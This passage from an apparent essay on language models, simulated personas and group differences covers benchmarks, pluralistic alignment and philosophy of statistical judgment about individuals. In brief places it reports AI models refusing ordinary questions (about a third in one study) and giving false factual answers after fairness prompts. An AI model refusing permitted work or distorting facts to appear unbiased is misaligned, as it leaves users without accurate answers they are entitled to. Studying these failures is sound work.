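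The survey would have to take place after the models' training ended, with the predictions already on record. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* shows that this is practical. Its researchers registered predictions for 22 questions before asking residents anything, so no model could have memorised the answers. Fourteen of the predicted averages were within 0.10 of the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1, but others were far off. The model predicted that 64 percent of residents had opened a window in the past day, but only 37.5 percent had.

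About 1,250 respondents per group would reduce the standard error of a typical gap to 2 points. Splitting each group's respondents into halves would provide a human benchmark. Small subgroups defined by more than one trait would need extra recruitment.

A study designed to explain the opposite results would have each model answer from a bare group label, from a full profile, and from a profile with earlier answers, using at least two prompt formats. Researchers would record both the sampled answers and the model's probability for every answer option, and fit the temperature on separate questions. They would also ask the model directly how each group answers and compare that with its answers in persona. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) recommends this comparison, and also recommends checking both the group averages and the difference between them. Giving the model another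 person's profile for some respondents would show whether it is answering from the group label.

The analysis would then report the discrepancy score, correlational accuracy, exaggeration ratio and dispersion accuracy alongside the error from guessing that the groups never differ. The three views predict different results.

| View | Where groups really differ | Where groups agree | After fitting the temperature |
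|---|---|---|---|
| Models hold accurate knowledge | Right direction, with much less error than guessing "no difference" | Little or no gap | Size and spread become roughly right |
| Personas are exaggerated portraits | Right direction, with gaps too large or spread too small | Small chance differences may grow | Exaggeration remains |
| Personas erase or invent differences | Many missing or reversed gaps | Clear gaps that people don't show | Direction stays wrong |

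The researchers would have to report these results separately for each kind of question and group, because one model could easily fit the first row on income, the second on party and the third on religion.

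## The case for stating accurate group differences

Such a study would show whether a model's picture of a group is accurate, but not whether the model should express it. The arguments for expressing it appeal to honesty, usefulness and the fair representation of minorities, and only the honesty argument is purely about facts.

### Honesty

Suppose again that 60 percent of retired people and 50 percent of students agree with a statement. A model that reports no gap is off by 10 points, and so is a model that reports a gap of 20. According to the honesty argument, these are the same kind of mistake and misinform a user equally, even though reporting no gap may sound kinder.

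In early 2024, Google suspended Gemini's image generator after it drew Black Vikings and Asian Nazis for users who had not asked for them. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, looked for similar errors about present-day America. They asked six language models which gender or racial group had the highest or lowest figure on each of 19 statistics, mostly official, such as the unemployment rate and life expectancy. GPT-4o was right 96 percent of the time on gender and 55 percent on race, where guessing would give 50 and 25 percent. The researchers suggest that inconsistent racial categories may explain the weaker result on race, so it isn't clear how many of the errors were evasions.

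They also proved that a model cannot both answer such questions correctly and vary its answers. Their variety score is 0 if a model always names the same group for a question and 1 if it names every group equally often. A model that is right a share $a$ of the time, with $k$ groups to choose from, can reach at most

$$g_k(a)=-\frac{a\ln a+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{k-1}}{\ln k}$$

With four groups, a model that is right 90 percent of the time can score no more than 0.31 for fairness, because the score rewards varied answers. Training a model to vary its answers to every question about groups would therefore make it worse at the factual ones. The same models did vary their answers about individuals, scoring 97 to 98 out of 100 for fairness on questions such as which of four people was least likely to have shoplifted. A model can evidently report a group difference without applying it to every individual.

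### Difference awareness

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness research has mostly rewarded models for ignoring groups. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. They define "difference awareness" as the ability to treat groups differently where the situation calls for it.

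Their benchmark separates two kinds of question. Descriptive questions have a factual answer, such as whether Black or White Americans are overrepresented in an occupation. Normative questions depend on values, such as whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or White management analysts. The researchers left out what they call correlation tests, which have a model complete a sentence like "The woman worked as" without specifying whether the answer should match the world as it is or as it should be.

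The benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The four descriptive sets cover religion by country, occupations, American law and asylum claims. The four normative sets cover harmful assumptions, offensive phrases, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. In each set, half the questions call for naming one group and half for treating the groups alike.

On the questions that call for a difference, let $A$ be the number of times the model names the right group, $B$ the wrong group and $C$ neither. On the equal-treatment questions, let $D$ and $E$ be the number of times it wrongly names the first or the second group. The two scores are

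$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{A+B+C}\qquad\text{CtxtAware}=\frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

DiffAware measures how often the model names the right group when a difference matters. CtxtAware falls when the model also names a group where it shouldn't. Suppose a model names the right group on 500 of the 1,000 difference questions and wrongly names a group on 100 of the others. It scores .50 on DiffAware and .83 on CtxtAware. A model that names groups more often, correctly on 900 of the difference questions and wrongly on 700 of the others, scores .90 and .56. Random answers score about .33 on both.

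Of the ten models tested in late 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o did best on two popular older fairness tests, scoring .95 or higher. On the new benchmark, they seldom scored above .75. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

The researchers then added instructions from earlier work on reducing bias, such as asking the model to make sure its answer was unbiased and free of stereotypes. DiffAware fell in nearly every case. The drop was larger on normative questions, but some models also stopped giving correct answers to factual ones. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was once it was told to be fair. The Colorado students who read an essay in favour of colour-blindness made a similar error. Prompts that encouraged difference awareness raised DiffAware but lowered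 CtxtAware.

Only the descriptive half of the benchmark supports the honesty argument. Someone who opposes a special effort to recruit Black management analysts may know exactly how few there are, but they would score badly on the affirmative-action questions because they disagree about values. Wang, Phan and colleagues accept that users may reject the values behind the normative sets, and advise against averaging the eight scores.

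In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that the problem arises partly because models can recognise relevant differences but default to the easier rule of treating everyone alike. They had ten models decide whether a situation called for different treatment before answering the question. This method gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and normative question set.

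However, the first step was itself biased. GPT-5.6-Luna called for different treatment in 97 percent of the affirmative-action questions and 11 percent of the cultural-appropriation questions, when the correct figure for both was 50 percent. In two of the four sets, even giving the models the wrong first-step answer hardly changed their final answers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that recognising the difference was the missing step.

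Ignoring a group doesn't guarantee fair treatment. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that further training to make models follow instructions and avoid harm made them look unbiased on direct questions but increased stereotyped word associations. The trained models were less likely to represent race internally when the context was ambiguous, and making them represent it more strongly reduced the bias. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), which aims to make answers independent of race and gender, checks for this kind of blindness by testing whether models still give different answers on 1,121 questions that require them.

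### Usefulness

Some questions can't be answered usefully without considering group differences. American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so a shop that bans headwear can refuse a baseball cap more easily than a hijab. A model that treats the two alike gives bad legal advice. Similarly, a company that tests a product on simulated shoppers can't learn whom to sell it to if shoppers of every age give the same answers.

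Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, collected 280 realistic questions about medicine, law, policy and education. A small Llama model handled group differences appropriately in 39.8 percent of its answers and refused to answer 34.3 percent of the questions. After the researchers trained it on explanations of when differences matter, appropriate answers rose to 77.5 percent and refusals fell to 3.0 percent.

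Medicine has some of the clearest cases for stating group differences, because some diseases are more common in people of certain ancestries. It also shows the danger of stating false differences. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which all four commercial models tested repeated discredited claims about race and the body. In another audit, GPT-4 misjudged how conditions vary between groups and wrote stereotyped patient descriptions. The usefulness argument therefore supports improving what models know about group differences. Making a model more willing to mention differences without improving that knowledge could do more harm. The benchmark by Wang, Phan and colleagues leaves out medical questions, so a high score on it is not evidence that a model is safe to consult about medicine.

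When simulated data omits a real group difference, it can hide the problem that policymakers are trying to solve. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, some racial disparities in the severity of mental illness were missing from the simulated population. A health department that planned services from such data would see little need to direct help to the groups that are worse off.

Officials may also need a model to predict an unfair outcome without recommending it. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested this with 697 pairs of equally qualified people in settings such as hiring, housing and criminal justice. For each pair, they asked models who was likely to get the better outcome and who should get it. In one example, two applicants for a technician's job differed only in race. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the White applicant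 would get the interview, citing documented discrimination, but picked the other applicant when told to choose. GPT-5.5 favored neither applicant in either answer.

The main score is the share of equal verdicts on "should" questions minus the share on "likely" questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged +0.55, Opus 4.6 +0.52 and GPT-5.5 −0.14. Some of the "should" questions included an instruction to choose one person, and without it GPT-5.5's score rose to +0.02. The score measures whether a model separates prediction from recommendation, not whether its predictions are right. It also depends on wording, since removing a single word such as "likely" or "should" from a simplified prompt moved a model's average by up to 0.46.

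### Representation

In a hypothetical country, nine tenths of the people belong to a majority group, and 70 percent of that group supports a policy. In the minority, 30 percent support it. A model that always answers "support" agrees with most of the majority and contradicts most of the minority. If companies or governments consult such a model instead of people, they miss the minority's most common view. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls this kind of problem the "tyranny of the average".

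Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, propose distributional pluralism as one remedy. A model is distributionally pluralistic for a population $G$ if it gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ as often as the population does:

$$p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)=p_G(y\mid x)$$

They contrast this with two other ways to handle disagreement. Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window (the range of ideas the public finds acceptable), requires a model to present every reasonable answer. Steerable pluralism requires it to adopt a particular perspective faithfully on request. The table applies each to a law that 60 percent of people want to keep, 30 percent want to amend and 10 percent want to repeal.

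| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional | Answers "keep" in about 60 of 100 runs, "amend" in 30 and "repeal" in 10 | Someone must choose the population, and common harmful views appear often |
| Overton | Presents all three positions in one answer, if all are reasonable | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak views may look as strong as the rest |
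| Steerable | Answers "repeal" when told to speak for people who want repeal | Broad labels can lead to stereotypes |

An accurate persona needs both steering and a realistic distribution. In the imaginary country, 66 percent of all people support the policy. A model that answered "support" 66 percent of the time when speaking as a member of the minority would match the national figure but still be wrong about the minority. Its answers should reflect the minority's perspective and reproduce the disagreement within that group. Researchers often treat these as separate goals. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, classifies tests that steer a model towards a demographic group as steerable, and tests that match a country's survey answers as distributional.

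Training that makes models more helpful may also make their answers less representative. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers before and after this training with real survey answers, measuring the distance between the two distributions, where 0 means they are identical. For American answers, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The models' answers also became less varied.

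*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) finds that few researchers have tried to correct a model's distribution directly. One method combines several models, each meant to represent a different community, and weights each by its community's share of the population. This assumes that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. The weights only set how much each model contributes, so they can't correct a model that caricatures its community.

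Distributional pluralism also does little for a person who asks a question once, because that person sees only one of the three answers in the table. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that developers should move from distributional to Overton pluralism. The representation argument is therefore strongest for simulated populations, where the answers from many runs appear together.

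### When a true figure misleads

The philosopher Sally Haslanger denies that women are more submissive than men, even though some facts seem to support the claim. In *Ideology, generics, and common ground*, she argues that making such a claim ordinarily lets listeners infer that it is true because of something about women themselves. Her later essay *The normal, the natural and the good* (2014) traces this inference to assumptions about the nature of groups that people bring to a conversation by default, without the speaker having to state them.

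Bare generics can imply that a trait is part of a group's nature, which is a good reason for a model to avoid them. This objection is weaker against a dated percentage for a particular population, which doesn't imply anything about anyone's nature. But numbers can still mislead. In some of their tests, Huang and colleagues told models which groups had the highest and lowest figures before asking them to choose between individuals. GPT-4o then chose someone of the gender with the highest figure 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For race, it chose someone from the racial group with the highest figure 50 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The statistics clearly affected the model's choices between individuals, whether or not those choices wronged anyone.

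Another objection is that data about the present may reflect past injustice. If employers long kept Black Americans out of a profession, an accurate count of its members partly reflects that exclusion. A model that repeats the count without this history can make the low number of Black members look natural, and a reader may conclude that nothing needs to change.

Supporters of difference awareness reply that leaving out group differences also hides the injustice. Wang, Phan and colleagues argue that people who ignore past discrimination find it easier to blame present gaps on innate differences. Showing that a profession excludes a group requires comparing the group's share of the profession with its share of the workforce. This is a strong defence of reporting the gap, but it doesn't justify every way a model might present the figure.

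### Whether context is enough

A model can add four things to a group difference: the spread within each group, the overlap between groups, the source and the cause. Spread and overlap counter the impression that everyone in a group is alike. If $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the shares of two groups that give answer $a$, their overlap is

$$\sum_a \min(p_a,q_a)$$

When 60 percent of retired people and 50 percent of students agree with a statement, the two groups' answers overlap by 90 percent (50 percent agreeing plus 40 percent disagreeing). If the groups are the same size, nine in ten retired people could be paired with a student who gives the same answer. The overlap and the 10-point gap are both accurate, but a reader who hears only about the gap will probably imagine less agreement.

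Citing a source for a figure shows when it was true and of whom, which makes it harder to mistake for something permanent or universal. It also lets readers check figures that a model produces without looking them up, and GPT-4o's errors about race show that such checks are necessary. Wang, Phan and colleagues suggest having models look up documents before they answer factual questions about groups.

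The cause of a group difference matters most to both objections, but a model can also most easily add a stereotype of its own when it explains that cause. Pan and colleagues asked a model whether a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when it hires a director of religious education. After training, the model correctly answered yes, but justified this by claiming that "Catholics possess superior moral understanding". The training made explanations more harmful on 435 of 1,624 questions, even as the answers became more accurate. In most of the severe cases, the trained model failed to point out a harmful assumption that the original model had identified.

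Further training on safer explanations reduced the harmful cases from 435 to 119. That training used the same 435 cases, so the method would probably do less well on new questions. Limiting explanations to one or two sentences during the first round of training reduced the harmful cases to 95, but accuracy on equal-treatment questions fell from 71.6 to 52.3 percent. When the evidence doesn't establish a cause, an honest explanation includes both that uncertainty and any discrimination that researchers have documented.

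A persona that speaks in character can't add most of this context. A simulated retired voter who opposes a tax has no reason to mention that 40 percent of retired voters support it. The disagreement among retired voters has to appear in the answers of other simulated voters, and whoever publishes the results has to supply the source and explain what the figures do not show about cause.

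## The case against applying group averages to a person

Even when it is honest to report that 60 percent of retired people agree with a statement, it can be a mistake to treat one retired woman as if she agreed. One reason is that most group averages are a poor guide to individuals. Philosophers have also argued that treating her this way can be wrong even when the guess is very likely to be right, though they disagree about why.

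### What an average is worth for one person

Suppose that groups A and B are the same size, and that 60 percent of A and 50 percent of B hold some view. Guessing that a member of A holds the view is wrong 40 percent of the time. For a member of B, either guess is wrong half the time, so guessing from group membership is wrong 45 percent of the time overall. Someone who knows only that 55 percent of all these people hold the view does best to guess that everyone does, which is also wrong 45 percent of the time. Knowing the group doesn't reduce errors here because it never gives a reason to change that guess.

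Knowing a person's group does help if the groups have different majorities. With 60 percent in A and 40 percent in B, it reduces the error rate from 50 to 40 percent. In the original case, it helps a guesser who can state a probability, but only slightly. Saying 60 percent for A and 50 for B, instead of 55 for both, lowers the mean squared error by 1 percent. The same 10-point gap could be a pollster's main finding.

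Individuating information can do far more. Suppose the person has answered a related question, to which 80 percent of those who hold the view say yes, compared with 20 percent of those who don't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the new odds that the person holds the view:

$$\frac{P(\text{view}\mid\text{answer})}{P(\text{no view}\mid\text{answer})}=\frac{p_G}{1-p_G}\times\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{view})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{no view})}$$

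$p_G$ is the share of the person's group that holds the view. For a member of A, the odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. A yes answer is four times as common among people who hold the view as among those who don't, so it raises the odds to 6, a probability of 86 percent. The last row of the table adds a second, separate question that is just as informative.

| What is known | Member of A | Member of B |
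|---|---|---|
| Group only | 60% | 50% |
| Group, and a yes | 86% | 80% |
| Group, and a no | 27% | 20% |
| Group, and two yeses | 96% | 94% |

Changing the answer from no to yes moves the estimate by about 60 points, while changing the group moves it by 6 or 7. Guesses based on the answer alone are wrong 20 percent of the time, and adding the group would not change any of them.

People's judgments mostly fit this calculation. In the studies of human judgment described earlier, clear information about a person affected judgments far more than the stereotype did. Digital twins look worse by this standard, because in the tests by Wang, Shan and Ku, the differences between groups of twins mostly followed the label in the prompt.

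But the arithmetic doesn't always favour the individual evidence. In *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, Gendler (2011) borrows an example from a CIA guide to intelligence analysis. A fighter plane attacks an American aircraft at twilight, and the American pilot identifies it as Cambodian. The pilot gets such identifications right 80 percent of the time, but 85 percent of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese. Most people put the chance that the plane was Cambodian well above 50 percent, but it is 41 percent. The pilot's report multiplies the odds that the plane was Cambodian by 4, as a yes does in the example above, but those odds start at only 15 to 85. Ignoring a base rate (the share of a group that has some trait) can therefore be a serious mistake when the base rate is far from even. If it is ever wrong to use group averages in such cases, it must be for some reason other than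 their weakness as evidence.

### A probable guess about a stranger

On the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom in 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington. As he walked through the club, a woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin was the club's first Black member and still one of very few, while nearly all of its many attendants were Black. Gendler points out that the woman does not seem to have neglected the base rate, whatever else she did wrong.

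Gendler argues that people in a society divided by race either remain ignorant of real differences between groups, and so reason badly, or learn about them and then have to work to keep the resulting associations from affecting how they treat others. She cites experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which most participants accepted that insurers could charge more in riskier neighbourhoods. Many of them, especially liberals, rejected this pricing once they learned that the risk was correlated with race. Gendler concludes that such a society seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

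One reply is that knowing a stereotype need not do harm. In *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*, Madva argues that people can know the stereotypes they need to know, for example to fight discrimination, as long as this knowledge does not come to mind when they are dealing with someone to whom it is irrelevant.

Puddifoot (2017), in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, goes further and denies that automatic stereotyping is usually the rational choice, even when the stereotype is true. Her later book *How Stereotypes Deceive Us* (2021) develops the argument. A true stereotype can lead people to overlook or forget details that don't fit it, and to read ambiguous behaviour as confirming it. A teacher who correctly believes that few students from some school go on to university may miss the signs that one of them could, and so judge that student less accurately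 than they would have without the belief.

This also limits the reassuring evidence about human judgment. Those experiments mostly gave people information about an individual and measured how they used it, so they are weaker evidence about whether a stereotype stops people from noticing such information. Puddifoot's argument is weaker when there is no other evidence for the base rate to distort, as when the teacher has only a list of names and schools.

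Language models have similar difficulty keeping a statistic from affecting decisions about individuals, as Huang, Yan and colleagues found when they tested GPT-4o.

### Whether the belief or the action is wrong

Philosophie.ch (2022), a Swiss philosophy portal, sets out four accounts of the woman's mistake.

| Account | Was her belief rational? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action view | Yes | She acted on it |
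| Pragmatism | Yes | Morally, she should not have held it |
| Statistical deficiency | No | Statistics alone never justify a belief about one person |
| Moral encroachment | No | The moral stakes called for better evidence |

Moral encroachment is the view that the moral stakes can affect whether a belief is justified, usually by raising the amount of evidence it needs. Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, traces one argument for it to the philosopher of science Richard Rudner. A scientist should demand more evidence that a drug with a lethal ingredient is safe than that a machine for stamping belt buckles works, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. Evidence never removes all risk of error, so how much is enough depends partly on who gets hurt if the belief is false.

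Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* makes this idea more precise. To accept a claim is to take it for granted and stop considering that it might be false. Bolinger argues that someone may accept a claim on merely statistical evidence only if the remaining doubt doesn't change which action is best. Suppose that handing the ticket to an attendant at once saves the woman a small delay, worth 1 unit, and that insulting a member does 50 units of harm. Handing it to Franklin is then the better choice only if the chance that he is an attendant exceeds 50/51, or about 98 percent. If the chance is 95 percent, she should wait for somebody in uniform.

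The argument depends on the insult being harmful, and a single mix-up over a coat may not seem harmful. Bolinger answers that the same people face this mistake again and again, because race is visible and lasting and many people use it to guess who has low status. Together, these mistakes limit their chances to be recognised as people with authority. She contrasts this with a Halloween party where Franklin comes dressed as an attendant. Anyone who gives him a coat check there makes the same factual mistake, but he has little to complain about because he chose the costume.

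Her view still allows some guesses from group membership. A guest may assume from across the room that Franklin works there and walk over, knowing that checking for a nameplate will correct any mistake before either of them speaks. The problem also isn't limited to race. If 500 people watch an event that sold 25 tickets, there is a 95 percent chance that any given spectator did not pay, but a court should not fine one of them on that basis alone.

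Basu also defends a bolder claim, that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, which she calls doxastic wronging. She argues that relationships consist partly of what people think of one another, and that people have good reason to care what others think of them. On this view, a mother who privately considers her daughter a failure has wronged her, even if she never shows it. The example is persuasive, but a daughter can expect more from her mother than strangers can expect from each other. Basu suggests more tentatively that even a true belief can wrong someone by invading their privacy. If she is right, a digital twin that correctly inferred a person's undisclosed religion could wrong that person because the inference was accurate.

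The traditional reply comes from evidentialists, who hold that only the evidence determines what a person should believe. On this view, morality governs what people do with their beliefs. The woman could reasonably have thought that Franklin was probably an attendant and still have been wrong to give him orders, when she could easily have waited. An advantage of this view is that it keeps belief tied to truth. *Moral encroachment and reasons of the wrong kind* raises a related objection, that the moral badness of a belief does not seem connected in the right way to its chance of being false. The paper directs this objection only at the radical version of moral encroachment, which Hirvelä attributes to Basu. The moderate version, which he attributes to Bolinger, counts only the moral badness of actions. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* raises a different difficulty. High stakes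 can also make some beliefs based on race easier to justify, which most supporters of moral encroachment do not want.

Another evidentialist reply is that the woman's belief did not fit her evidence. Basu describes the philosopher Georgi Gardiner's argument that the woman failed to consider the relevant possibility that Franklin was a member, despite good evidence for it: the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not. Suppose that 99 in every 100 Black men at the club were attendants, but only 1 attendant in 200 was out of uniform. The odds that a Black man in a suit was an attendant would then be 99 to 200, a probability of about 33 percent. Basu responds that the woman should have considered the possibility even if Franklin had been an attendant, because ignoring it would be racist. Since the uniform was such a strong clue, the original story doesn't seem to show that relying on accurate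 base rates can wrong someone. But this reply doesn't apply to the spectator at the event, about whom nobody knows anything except that he was there.

Much of this dispute makes no practical difference for a language model. Bolinger objects to taking a claim about a person for granted, but not to assigning it a high probability. An evidentialist objects to acting on the claim when a mistake would do too much harm. Both would let a model report that 95 percent of some group are attendants, but would object if it then addressed a particular man in that group as an attendant.

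### Seeing people as individuals

The philosopher Lawrence Blum argues in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping* (2004) that being seen as an individual is an important way of being acknowledged as a person, and that stereotyping denies people this. His objection doesn't depend on the harm that mistakes cause. He adds that stereotypes hide the variety within a group. Someone who thinks of Asian Americans as model students may overlook those who are struggling at school and forget that the successful ones go to parties and fall in love.

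Blum reserves the word "stereotype" for false or misleading generalisations that people hold rigidly, so criticisms of stereotyping don't automatically apply to accurate averages, which he discusses separately. When he wrote, Latino students had the highest dropout rate of any major ethnic or racial group in the United States. Blum thinks this does not entitle a teacher to treat a Latino student as a likely dropout, but that it may justify watching more closely for signs of trouble and offering help sooner. Both responses draw on the same statistic, but the teacher who watches for signs of trouble is still gathering evidence about the student.

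Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, argues that people can rightly object to being judged by a group average even when the average is accurate. In 1965, employees at Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter, refused to serve anyone who looked gay or transgender, after management told them not to serve troublemakers. Protesters asked Dewey's to judge customers by their behaviour. Beeghly argues that their complaint would have been valid even if these customers had been rowdier on average, because a quiet customer would still have gone unserved.

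Beeghly doesn't think that judging people by their group is always wrong. In her example, a five-year-old who loses her mother in a supermarket looks for somebody in a uniform and expects that person to help. The child treats the employee purely as a member of a group, but she wrongs nobody. Failing to see someone as an individual therefore can't by itself explain why stereotyping is wrong when it is. Other explanations remain possible, such as harm, disrespect or support for an unjust social order.

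In the citizenship case *Nguyen v. INS*, a rule based partly on averages for mothers and fathers overrode what was known about one father. Beeghly recounts that Nguyen had lived with his father in Texas since the age of six, but lost his claim to citizenship because his father had missed the deadline for the paperwork. Whatever the averages were, they had little bearing on whether this father had cared for his son.

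Defenders of general rules can reply that institutions often can't examine every case. Blum describes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's argument that it can be reasonable to make all pilots retire at 60, although some older pilots would fly as well as younger ones. This is a good defence of some rules, but every pilot who works long enough reaches 60, while a rule based on race or sex burdens the same people throughout their lives, the pattern Bolinger objects to. The defence is also weaker when the institution already has information about the individual, as with a digital twin whose prompt contains hundreds of the person's own answers.

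In a simulated poll, Blum's argument is an objection to the loss of variety within a group, since an invented respondent has no individuality to ignore. Accurate averages don't prevent that loss. If every simulated Latino student were slightly less likely than average to finish school, and all of them talked alike, the dropout rate could be correct and real students could still fairly resent the portrayal.

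### Speaking for a group without its members

Some critics object to simulating members of a group, no matter how varied and lifelike the simulations are. William Agnew and colleagues made a well-known version of this objection in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024). The paper surveyed proposals to replace human participants in research and product design with language models. The stated benefits were lower costs and more diverse data. Agnew and colleagues argued that the proposals conflict with values that research and design with human participants are supposed to serve, including representation and inclusion.

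Their argument assumes that people who take part in research do more than supply data. Suppose a city wants to know whether blind residents can use its new buses. Residents who test a bus can say that the survey asks about the wrong thing, refuse to continue, or come back a year later to ask why nothing has changed, which gives them some influence over a decision that affects them. If the city consults simulated blind residents instead, it may get similar answers, but no blind person gains any influence. Blind residents also haven't agreed to let the model speak for them, and it has no standing to do so because they didn't choose it and can't dismiss it.

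Accuracy would remove part of this objection. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that a persona with impaired vision often resembled sighted people's idea of blindness, and a better model might stop attributing outsiders' ideas to members. But it would not give members any influence. Even a perfect election forecast could not replace the vote, because an election also gives citizens the power to decide. Amin, Tian and colleagues argue that a model may estimate a group's judgment better than individual members do. This supports using the model as a source of information but leaves open who should be consulted.

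A persona's only link to the group it represents is text that the group's members may or may not have written. Defenders of simulation can point out that an opinion poll of a thousand adults also represents millions of people who never agreed to it, and that few people consider this unjust. But the poll's respondents are members of the public who chose to answer, and in a random sample any of the others might have been asked.

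The defender's better reply is that many simulations replace nobody. A researcher who tests a questionnaire on personas before giving it to real people replaces no one and may waste less of the participants' time. A small charity that could never afford a survey may have to choose between a simulation and guesswork. The risk for the charity is that a cheap simulation becomes a reason never to pay for a real survey, and the objection grows stronger as simulated answers begin to determine decisions.

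Replacing real participants would also make accuracy harder to establish. Opinions change, and only new answers from real members of a group can show whether a model still describes them correctly. A city that relies more on simulated residents because they were accurate in the past will collect fewer of those answers.

Consent is easier to obtain for a digital twin than for a group persona. Each person Park and colleagues interviewed could decide whether to take part, and a person with a twin can in principle inspect its answers and withdraw permission. No blind resident can give or withdraw permission for all the others. An organisation that represents blind people could approve a particular use and check the results, which would give the simulation some legitimacy, although its members might disagree about the approval.

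## What a model should express in each kind of task

People who want models to state group differences usually have questions about groups in mind, while people who object tend to think of an individual, such as one job applicant or one club member in a suit. Some of their disagreement may come from picturing different tasks. To test this, suppose again that 60 percent of retired people and 50 percent of students agree with a statement, for example that their city should spend more on buses. Only the task changes between the rows below.

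| Task | Accurate | Caricature | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about the groups | "60 and 50 percent agree" | "Retired people want more buses and students don't" | "Age makes no difference" |
| Simulating 1,000 members of each group | 600 and 500 agree | 900 and 200 agree | 550 and 550 agree |
| Writing fictional characters | Any one character will do, but about 600 in 1,000 retired characters agree | Nearly every retired character agrees | Retired and student characters agree equally often |
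| Helping a user who mentions being retired | Takes retirement into account where it matters, and leaves her opinion on buses open | Assumes she wants more buses | Ignores her retirement even when she asks about pensions |
| Judging a retired applicant for a job with a bus campaign | Starts at 60 percent and then goes by what she says | Takes her support for granted | Starts at the same figure as for a student |

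### Questions about a group

The two sides are closest on factual questions. Exaggerating a gap between groups (caricature) and understating it (shrinkage) both misinform the user. Caricature also wrongs the people it describes, and shrinkage hurts anyone who needs the gap to be known, such as a group with high unemployment. Most of the philosophers who object to judging a person by a group average don't object to reporting the average.

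They may still disagree about loaded questions. If a user asks why students are too selfish to pay for buses, a direct answer accepts a false premise, since half of them would pay. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 revision of the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, clarifies how they should handle false or unsupported premises. That helps when the premise is false, but not when a user asks twenty questions about one group's crime figures and nothing else. Every answer could be correct and the conversation as a whole could still give a lopsided picture of the group. A defender of accuracy can say that the user chose the questions, while a critic can say that the model should have added context, and better data would not settle their disagreement.

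### Simulated populations

The table's second row covers errors in the averages, but in a simulation the wrong spread can do as much damage. Suppose a health department simulates a district of 100,000 people to plan treatment for depression. On a severity scale, the real average is 50, the standard deviation is 10, and anyone above 65 needs treatment. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 6,700 people need treatment. A model with exactly the right average but a standard deviation of 4 would estimate that 9 people do.

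This harms group members who are far from the average. Everyone near the average would find the simulation accurate, so a quick check with typical members would probably miss the problem.

If a model exaggerates the gap between students and other groups, a bus campaign might believe that only 200 in 1,000 students agree with it and give up on them, when 500 already do. Understating gaps hurts groups whose needs differ from everyone else's, especially if nobody has surveyed them separately.

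Both sides want any simulations that exist to be accurate, though critics would add that even a perfect one gives a group's members no say. They also disagree about how to handle ugly opinions. If 15 percent of some group holds a hostile view of immigrants, an accurate simulation of 1,000 members includes 150 people who express it. A researcher who studies prejudice needs those 150, and a model that leaves them out makes the public look more tolerant than it is. But the same 150 answers posted online under invented names would just be hostile messages about immigrants. It seems more sensible to restrict what people do with the output than to soften the answers, which would spoil the research.

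### Fictional characters

A poll can't show that a single invented character is wrong, but it can show that a large group of them is skewed. If 60 percent of retired people want more buses, and a writing tool gives a thousand users one retired character each, about 600 of the characters should want more buses. Chance would rarely move that count by more than about 30, so it could not explain a count of 970. No user would notice the skew, because each sees only one character.

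It is less clear what the thousand characters should match. Suppose nine in ten nurses are women. Making 900 of 1,000 fictional nurses women is accurate, making all of them women is caricature, and making 500 of them women is shrinkage. Some publishers would choose 500 to show boys that the job is open to them. The honesty argument against that choice is weak because nobody promised readers a representative sample. The objection to caricature still holds, because a tool that makes every nurse a woman and every rancher gruff gives all readers the same few characters. For fiction, variety is probably a better target than matching a census.

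A count of traits can also miss what makes a character a stereotype. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied Persona-L, a system for building a character with Down syndrome and chatting with it. The system draws on published real-world material to keep its answers factual. Ten people who had supported people with Down syndrome, as relatives, professional carers or therapists, each made three characters and explored one in depth.

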